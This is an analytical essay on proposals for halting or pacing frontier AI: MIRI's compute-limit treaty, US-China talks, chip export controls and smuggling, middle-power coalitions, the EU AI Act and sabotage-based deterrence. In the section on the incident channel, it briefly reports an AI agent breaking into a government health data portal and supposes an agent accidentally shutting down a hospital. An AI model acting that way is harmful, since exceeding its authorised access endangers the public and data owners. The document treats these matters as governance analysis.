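Under the draft, an executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join, and a few powerful ones might later sit on the council. But they want few governments to have a say in revising the rules, so the coalition can react quickly when the technology changes.

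The central rule limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model. The last column of the table is based on an assumed H100 speed of 10^15 operations a second.

| Training compute | Rule | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than about 116 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | About 1 to 116 |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted | About 1 or fewer |

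The upper limit on training compute is far below what leading developers already use. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, and Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit by Epoch's rough estimate. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

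Governments would have to track new chips and find existing ones, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. They would then gather the chips at sites where inspectors have physical access. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, anywhere else. A small owner with 16 H100s could easily pass the lower limit unnoticed, since it would take only about a week, but reaching the upper limit would take about two years.

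Limits on compute weaken as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, after about six years a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that needs 500 times as much compute today. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold.

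The draft therefore also bans research that brings AI closer to superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

The restrictions would stay until researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in controlling AI and governments could prevent misuse. That might take decades, which is a long time for two rivals to keep an agreement. If each country had an independent 2% chance of withdrawing in any year, the agreement would have only a 45% chance of lasting twenty years.

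### How two powers would deal with the rest

Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt "must extend to all countries", because a US pause alone might gain only six months, and a joint US-Chinese pause without wider enforcement a couple of years. But MIRI also maintains, in a post defending the draft, that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker". MIRI wants the halt to apply everywhere, but not every government has to sign, because a coalition can stop developers in countries that haven't.

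The coalition's main tool is control of the chip supply. Members would not sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, and would not let outsiders train prohibited models remotely on members' chips. They would also ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and have part of their costs paid.

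In Barrett's example of 20 states, two founders could bring in the other 18 if each founder imposed a penalty of more than 3.5 units on every outsider. The United States and China may well have that much power over most countries. But if only they held back, each would lose 4 units, so they would need to be confident that others would follow soon.

The United States and China also could not cut off the supply of chips, their agreement's main means of pressure, without at least three other governments. MIRI counts Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players too, and a lasting block would need South Korea as well. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would probably refuse to sign a treaty with it as a state, so the United States might have to secure Taiwan's cooperation separately.

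MIRI concedes that outsiders would be a burden even if they never built anything dangerous, because the coalition would have to monitor them. Suppose there are 190 states, monitoring each outsider costs 1 unit a year, and members split the cost equally. Each member would pay 94 units in a coalition of two, 18 in a coalition of ten, and 0.9 in a coalition of a hundred. The cost per member is therefore highest when the coalition most needs new members, and it is hardest to bear for small countries with few intelligence resources. MIRI answers that the United States, China and other large economies would pay for most of the early monitoring.

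Members could also use outsiders to cheat. A government might secretly move its research to a country without inspectors, and even unfounded suspicion of this could damage trust. Researchers could also move on their own, and even a few of them could greatly help a small programme. MIRI's proposal would make it illegal for members' citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. It would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. These measures would deter many people, but Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear network showed how much damage one determined expert can do.

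Companies would also resist. A firm outside the agreement would not have to pay for inspections, so it could charge less than its competitors inside. Firms in countries considering joining would then lobby against it, and MIRI expects their reluctance to spread. The import ban would protect members' firms at home, but not when they sell in countries that stayed out.

MIRI says participation should ideally be at least as high as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By MIRI's own argument, this would not be enough, because four nuclear-armed states are outside that treaty and MIRI believes a single reckless project could cause human extinction. MIRI also cites North Korea as an example of how to treat a country that defies the rules, but North Korea built its bombs despite the sanctions.

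MIRI could give a better reply by pointing to the chip supply. North Korea could make a nuclear bomb, but it could not make an advanced AI chip, and almost no other country could make one alone. A coalition of China, the United States and their close allies would have much tighter control over AI hardware than the nuclear powers ever had over uranium, though this would help only as long as dangerous AI requires a very large number of chips.

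### Could Washington and Beijing trust each other?

Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China would not trust each other. Each would expect the other to hide chips, so voluntary declarations would not reassure either side. Their draft agreement lets each country use its own intelligence gathering to look for violations, and a credible suspicion could lead to an inspection within 24 hours. Whistleblowers could get asylum.

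Inspectors could still miss a small violation. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's would be about four times the upper limit, but it takes only about 460 H100s running for 100 days, or fewer than one in 3,000 of the chips in China. But a government that hid such a run would gain little, since models of that quality already exist. To get far ahead, it would probably have to hide many thousands of chips and their electricity use, or find much better methods in secret. Secret research would be harder to detect, because a small group of researchers leaves few traces.

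Inspection has drawbacks, as it did in 1946. Scher and colleagues admit that it could leak sensitive information. China would also have to reveal its smuggled chips, which make up about a third of all the compute in China if Epoch's median estimate is right. An honest declaration would expose the smuggling networks, so the two governments would probably need to agree on an amnesty before they could count the chips.

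The dispute over these chips is getting worse. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls, and on 4 December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain". According to the Gulf News article *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, the warning came hours after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips.

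### Who would give up more?

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, but they argue that the race is more dangerous for everyone, including the leader. During the halt, the United States would keep its existing models and most of the world's chips to run them on, and China could not legally train anything larger. The United States would therefore mainly give up the chance to turn a lead of about seven months into a decisive one.

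That is still a lot to ask of a government that expects to win and to control the result. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A halt with inspections would answer part of this argument by keeping China from training more capable models, but it would do nothing about the Chinese models that hackers already have.

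China could object that the same halt favours the United States, which has about seven times as much compute. A halt that left the export controls in place would preserve that difference. The obvious trade would be to give China access to American chips, at monitored sites, in return for inspections. But *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Washington kept chip controls out of its talks with Beijing about AI incidents.

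### Enforcement and the risk of war

If a state or company moved towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with sanctions. It could then use cyberattacks, then seize or disable the hardware, and in extreme cases destroy the project. MIRI says members should limit the scope of any such action and the harm to bystanders.

The argument for accepting the risk of war is that humanity might survive a war but might not survive an uncontrolled superintelligence. If the threat of force is credible, the coalition may also never have to use it. Without an agreement, states that feared a rival's project might attack it anyway, with fewer warnings and no agreed steps to take first.

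These arguments are reasonable when the target is a small country, but Russia and India have nuclear weapons and could retaliate. MIRI also concedes that a state might race for superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. If members of the agreement had their own chips and doubted they could stop that state, they might abandon the agreement and race too.

The draft makes such a dash easier by letting the world keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them might force a violator to spend ten years or more rebuilding, which would give the others much more time to respond. They kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

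The worst case is a violation by the United States or China. A state that leaves the agreement must spend twelve months helping to neutralise its AI facilities, but nobody could safely force either power to do so. The other power could impose sanctions, resume its own development or attack a nuclear-armed rival. Enforcement between the two would depend mostly on the threat to restart the race. That may be enough if both fear the race, as in Grace's stag hunt.

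### Two governments over everyone else

A country that never signed the agreement could lose access to chips and face sabotage under rules made by two foreign powers. Scher and colleagues say this division of power reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". The arrangement is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the two powers would have to obey the same limits as everyone else. But they would still have most of the chips and control who could use the coalition's clusters.

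Scher and colleagues also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They think an unrestricted race is a greater threat to freedom, since it might leave superintelligence under the control of between one and ten people. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. For someone who thinks it is remote, the surveillance would be a certain cost and the benefit a speculative one. (Critics of far-reaching AI treaties also fear a step towards world government.)

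China's stated policy does not fit a two-country arrangement either. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. He adds that China is willing to keep talking to Washington, and calls those talks an important path towards AI that benefits people widely and part of building stable relations. Beijing might drop its support for a central UN role for a good enough deal, but other governments would remind it of its earlier position.

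### What the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who thought that such talks would give Washington useful information about China's advances and weaknesses. The talks can therefore be worthwhile to a government that does not intend to slow down AI development.

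The first session took place in September during a round of trade talks, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. On 25 and 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, compares the two texts.

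| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Bilateral communication channel | Bilateral communication channel |

Apart from the name, the texts are almost identical. Both promise talks and a way to send warnings, and neither passage limits development or provides for inspections. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no date for opening the channel. It was also unclear which incidents would call for a warning and what each side would have to tell the other.

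Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger for a warning between the United States and China to be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital as an example.

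Even for a warning channel, two members may be too few. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, and a channel between the United States and China would not have reached Australia. Since AI agents can reach computers anywhere, the countries that most need a warning may often be outside the channel. Adding other governments would not be very difficult, because sending a warning takes little effort.

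On 10 November Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China, in its account of the meeting, promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The understanding on human control of military decisions also dates from this meeting.

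UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the United States and China had set the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place or what it produced.

| Aim of an agreement | Position between the two governments |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Agreed in principle, with the details open |
| Sharing safety standards | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, but there is no common standard |
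| Pacing development | No agreement |
| Halting development | No agreement |

Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as political support grew. The incident channel could be a first step in their plan, though it could also be the last. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

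### What each side says it wants

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China agreed. Xi sounded more cautious at the White House, saying that AI must always remain under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Trump was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. VOA reported that he went further in Shenzhen, where he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called it "almost completely good" but added that people had to watch it.

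Xi repeated his position in Shenzhen, asking for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His request is compatible with a treaty on restraint, but also with racing carefully. Xi did not offer to slow Chinese development, and his government's most specific complaint is about American chip controls. He Weiwen, a researcher at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, wants the United States to take concrete steps to undo the harm from its new rules.

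Gilad Abiri, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggests that the two governments take their talks a little further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The talks would then cover the second aim, shared standards, and perhaps pacing if a failed test could delay a release.

The main obstacle to MIRI's plan is the attitude of the two governments it starts with, especially the American one. Trump says he refuses to slow down because of the race with China and the benefits of the technology. Verified Chinese restraint could remove the first reason, but it would not change his view that AI is almost completely good. Scher and colleagues believe leaders would act if they understood the danger. In September several heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown, but two months later Trump still opposed any control.

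Both leaders also rely heavily on their personal relationship. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Trump has about two years left in office, and a halt might have to last for decades, so it would need inspectors and laws that his successors could not easily abandon.

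Chinese companies are preparing to do without American chips. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei's. The new American controls have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models, but they also give Chinese developers another reason to switch to domestic chips. As China makes more of its own chips, other countries will find its computing power harder to track, and inspectors will depend more on Beijing's cooperation.

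## Could a coalition work without the United States or China?

The United States and China may never agree on more than a channel for communicating about incidents, so some proposals leave out one or both governments.

### Democracies without China

Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes it as an informal coalition that would work closely with private AI companies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI. Its members would control the supply chain, scale up quickly and deny authoritarian states chips and the machines that make them. They would also offer a share of AI's benefits to authoritarian states that stopped competing. Amodei proposed this because he thinks democracies need to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world".

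Under the entente, members would restrain outsiders while speeding up their own AI development. If it worked perfectly, it would hold back the four Chinese companies at or near the frontier but not the five American ones. It could still help a later slowdown, because a coalition with a long lead could use some of that time to work on safety. But its members would have to be willing to stop racing once they were ahead.

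The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. The strongest objection is that a system nobody can control is as dangerous in a democracy as anywhere else. Amodei himself, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring, a doubt that applies to the entente's members too.

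### What the export controls slowed

The closest real-world test of the entente is the effort to keep advanced chips from China. The United States restricted sales of the best AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. Together, these controls have pushed Chinese factories towards less advanced methods and slowed the growth of China's compute, according to *Huawei still can’t match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* (Tom’s Hardware).

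Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that this share has fallen over time and is smaller than that of any single top American cloud company. Even on very generous assumptions about production, Huawei's output of computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

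The effect on Chinese models has been much smaller. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, yet Chinese models have trailed by only about seven months on average. This may be partly because the shortage pushed Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that they had to find engineering solutions to their lack of chips. For example, many of their models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, which saves computing power. A chip embargo can therefore speed up the search for methods that need fewer chips. No one knows how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls, since they might have bought far more chips and still found the same methods.

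### How China got computing power anyway

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, or 14% of the world's compute, by adding up every source it identifies. A separate estimate, based on the compute Chinese models need for training and use, came to nearly the same figure.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Share |
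|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

About half of the total therefore came from smuggling or renting. The estimate for rented chips is the least certain, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

Even some legal purchases went against the purpose of the controls. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia made versions of its chips for China that did arithmetic about as fast as the originals but exchanged data with each other more slowly. Chinese customers bought these for a year before the US government banned them too. Nvidia's next version, the H20, had only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its best chip at the time, but it moved data in and out of memory quickly, which made it good at running trained models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s.

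Smuggling grew as the rules tightened. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the median estimate of smuggled compute triples from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 in total. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, which explains much of the wide range in its estimate.

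The typical smuggling case involves a little-known company that orders far more chips than it could use. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who had compared the two could have seen the problem.

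The case of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, is harder to judge. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese customers such as Alibaba. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025, but later said it had identified substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. American prosecutors are investigating the company but had announced no charges against it when Business Today published *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the same report.

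Renting was easier than smuggling because it appeared to be legal. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold time on them to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of American AI chips.

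### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States moved to stop such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. Anyone supplying covered chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centres already providing such computing power have 90 days to get one.

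According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of processing performance, counted across data centres that work as one. That is about 760 H100s, just over 1% of the number needed to complete a training run like Grok 4's in 100 days. But 760 H100s could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's in about two months. The limit is therefore strict enough for a policy of keeping China behind the frontier, but much too loose for a halt at the level MIRI proposes.

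By ChinaTalk's figures, China would lose about 36% of its compute if the rule ended all Chinese rentals. By the formula for how long a hardware gap lasts, better methods would make up that loss in about five months if they cut the compute needed threefold a year, and in two months if they cut it sixteenfold a year. The real effect will probably be smaller, because some data centres will get licences and small rentals can continue.

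The rule also shows that a coalition's leader can impose restrictions on its own partners. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. Singapore is not exempt, even though it signed the American declaration on AI supply chains. The Bureau of Industry and Security also maintains that the rentals had been illegal since 2023.

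### Washington's change of course on chip sales

The American government had opened one route to China while it was closing another. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The following month, officials began to judge each application separately instead of presuming they would refuse it. The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* lists the main conditions: a third party had to review the chips, China could not use them for military purposes, and it could receive at most half as many as American customers bought. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

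The scale of US-approved AI chip sales to China became public on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced the release of licensing data. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies asked to send China 3.4 million chips in the six months to May 2026, and the US government approved 879,000. The approved chips included 75,000 for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, both on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing.

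An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so Washington approved more computing power in six months than Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China through 2025. The applications covered nearly twice the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts inside China. This suggests the earlier ban had kept a lot of computing power out of China, though some companies may have asked for more than they expected to receive.

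Most of the approved H200 chips did not reach mainland China, largely because Beijing restricted imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 got through. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

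This record is mixed evidence for the entente. A few democracies limited China's access to hardware for years without its consent. But the American government, which the plan relies on most, relaxed the controls on its own, and its allies could do little about it. Even if the Netherlands refuses to sell China lithography machines, it cannot stop Nvidia from selling China finished chips. An entente's controls would therefore weaken whenever the United States chose to relax its own.

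### Middle powers without either superpower

A proposal from late 2025 argues that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence and have almost no control over how safely the superpowers run it. A middle power may have to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, a strategy the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". The proposal favors a treaty through which middle powers deter everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

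Treaty members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. They would also agree in advance on red lines for dangerous research and on a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would start with stricter export controls, then escalate to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. An outsider could avoid these measures by joining a system of inspections such as MIRI's.

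The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The table applies this test using 2025 estimates of GDP (IMF, at market exchange rates) and population (UN).

| Group | World GDP | World population | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% | No |
| India | 4% | 18% | No |
| European Union and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
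| European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same group with Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria, Pakistan | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| European Union and all of Africa | 20% | 24% | Barely |

The rich democracies easily pass the GDP test but have less than half the population they need. Adding India would be enough to meet the population requirement. The smallest practical group is therefore the European Union and India, 28 governments in all, which also passes if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity. Without India, the rich countries would need several very populous partners.

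These tests measure economic weight and legitimacy, but they are a poor measure of control over AI. The Montreal Protocol's entry-into-force threshold counted members' share of the restricted chemicals. The middle-power treaty could take effect without binding any of the nine leading developers, and with its members controlling only one link in the chip supply chain, the Dutch lithography machines. Adding Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would bring in most of the other links outside the United States. An agreement that depends on export controls would gain more from adding those three than from adding countries with another billion people.

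### Pressure on one member at a time

A superpower can weaken a coalition by targeting individual members. It can threaten one with a tariff, offer another a trade deal and remind a third that it depends on the superpower for defense. The European Union is especially exposed because its sanctions normally require the consent of all 27 governments, so winning over one government may be enough to block sanctions.

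The proposal is designed to limit retaliation by a superpower in two ways. Members would impose each penalty together, following a published scale, so an angry superpower would have no single government to blame. Penalties would also start only after the coalition passed the 20% thresholds, so the first countries could sign without provoking anyone or facing high costs while they were still weak. Later, as in Barrett's model of a trade penalty, each new member would make staying out more expensive. The hope is that one superpower would eventually join because doing so would badly weaken the other.

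Joint penalties would help a coalition resist tariffs, and its members could also share the losses. If a superpower's tariffs cost one member $30 billion a year, thirty members could in principle compensate it by paying $1 billion each. But no member could replace the military protection that the United States gives Japan, South Korea and most European states. Taiwan depends on that protection even more. The countries with the most power over the chip supply are therefore also among those with the most to lose from defying the United States. India has signed the American declaration on AI supply chains, and the Netherlands was expected to follow.

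The authors concede that a superpower may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory if it believes superintelligence is within reach, and that even economic isolation may not stop it then. That would leave force, but most members have no means of using it against a nuclear power, and many lawyers would dispute that a research project can count as an armed attack. The coalition would therefore have to succeed early, when diplomacy and trade might still be enough, but governments are least likely to accept the necessary sacrifices while the danger still seems distant.

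### What Europe can ask of foreign developers

The European Union's AI Act shows what a bloc can demand without either superpower's consent. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the Act presumes it poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

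These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require changes, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

Those powers are so new that the developers' earlier choices are better evidence of Europe's influence. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Most of the leading American developers thus accepted European rules on safety, even though their own government had no such law.

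Meta had already shown the limits of this influence. In 2024 it withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. It was objecting mainly to European data protection law, since most of the AI Act did not yet apply. Meta kept developing the models and released them elsewhere.

Europe's power over foreign AI developers depends on how the cost of complying with its rules compares with the value of its market. Testing a model and reporting incidents costs a developer very little compared with its European sales, but giving up frontier AI would cost it far more than those sales are worth. A developer could also comply and still train a dangerous system at home, as long as it did not offer that system in Europe. Market access can spread a safety standard beyond the countries that adopt it, but it is a weak way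 to stop a training run in the United States or China.

### Bargaining for access or building a rival

Many people instead advise middle powers to bargain for access to the superpowers' AI or to build their own. Bargaining is the more modest aim. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could promise to keep supplying equipment and memory in return for guaranteed use of the best models and a say in how developers test them. A superpower could grant this without giving up its lead, but it could withdraw access later, especially if its factories no longer needed those suppliers. The bargain would also do nothing to prevent a disaster in an American or Chinese laboratory.

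A joint project would make its members less dependent on the United States and China. The chips already outside those countries would be more than enough to train a frontier model, although American companies may own many of them. The project could publish its safety research, and its members would have something to trade in later negotiations.

A new project run by the coalition would also add another developer that an agreement must restrain. If each of the nine leading developers had an independent 5% chance of building something disastrous, adding a tenth with the same chance would raise the probability that at least one does so from 37% to 40%. That increase might be acceptable if the new project was unusually careful and persuaded others to be as careful. If it made the leading developers hurry, the risk could rise by more than three percentage points.

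Middle powers can't easily follow both the advice to trade chipmaking equipment for access to AI and the advice to join a treaty that cuts off the equipment when a buyer crosses a red line. A government that has promised the equipment cannot then withhold it. The treaty would require that government to give up its fairly certain access to AI in the hope of a much larger benefit for everyone.

### Restraint by threat

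States might also hold back on advanced AI without joining a coalition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states have reason to disable a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeds. If the rival loses control of the superintelligence, everyone's survival is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. In their view, a government that expects such an attack will not start a project, or will stop short of the point that provokes one. They therefore warn against a crash programme to build superintelligence in the United States, which they expect would typically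 end in extreme escalation.

Mutual deterrence through threats of sabotage would not require any government to sign anything, and the threats would apply even to a holdout that thinks AI is safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a race speeds them up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from researchers at MIRI, says such a regime may emerge by default. The threats could range from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. As precedents, the paper cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's.

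Those precedents are less encouraging than they look. North Korea still built a bomb, and none of the targeted countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and China both can, which makes each more cautious about attacking the other's data centres and makes threats to do so less credible.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that the standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Both conditions may weaken. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If developers also protected their projects against cyberattack, a state could stop a rival only by threatening missile strikes, and a crisis could turn into a war very quickly.

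Governments could also make mistakes, because a large training run for a new chatbot may look much like an attempt at superintelligence, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. If there were a 3% chance each year that one side misread the other and attacked, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be 26%. A government could also miss a real attempt, particularly one that relied more on better methods than on a huge number of chips.

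MAIM also leaves out most of the world. Few states could disable a well-defended American or Chinese project, so the others would depend on the United States and China to police each other. Neither country is likely to sabotage its own companies or those of a close ally.

The two powers could make the standoff safer by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack and letting each other check that their large data centres were not running such projects. They would then be negotiating much of what MIRI's draft agreement contains, including limits on training and inspectors to verify compliance.

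## Must every company agree?

Governments may threaten each other's projects, but companies can also slow down voluntarily. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Dario Amodei used the same phrase for a plan to slow the industry. Several developers have since delayed some of their own work. They have not announced a joint slowdown, and some do not want one.

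### What slowing alone costs

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Such leads are rare. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are seldom more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A six-week delay would cut a three-month lead roughly in half.

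Customers are the most obvious loss, since a business that buys AI to write software can often switch quickly to a better model. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that pausing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". It adds that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

Ambitious researchers may want to work on the best models, but racing drives some of them away. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His colleague Joe Benton had left two weeks earlier, saying companies were underinvesting in safety, as Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

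Amodei tries to use recruits' preference for responsible practices to put pressure on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This pressure may persuade a rival to publish a safety report, but the rival would give up much more by delaying a model.

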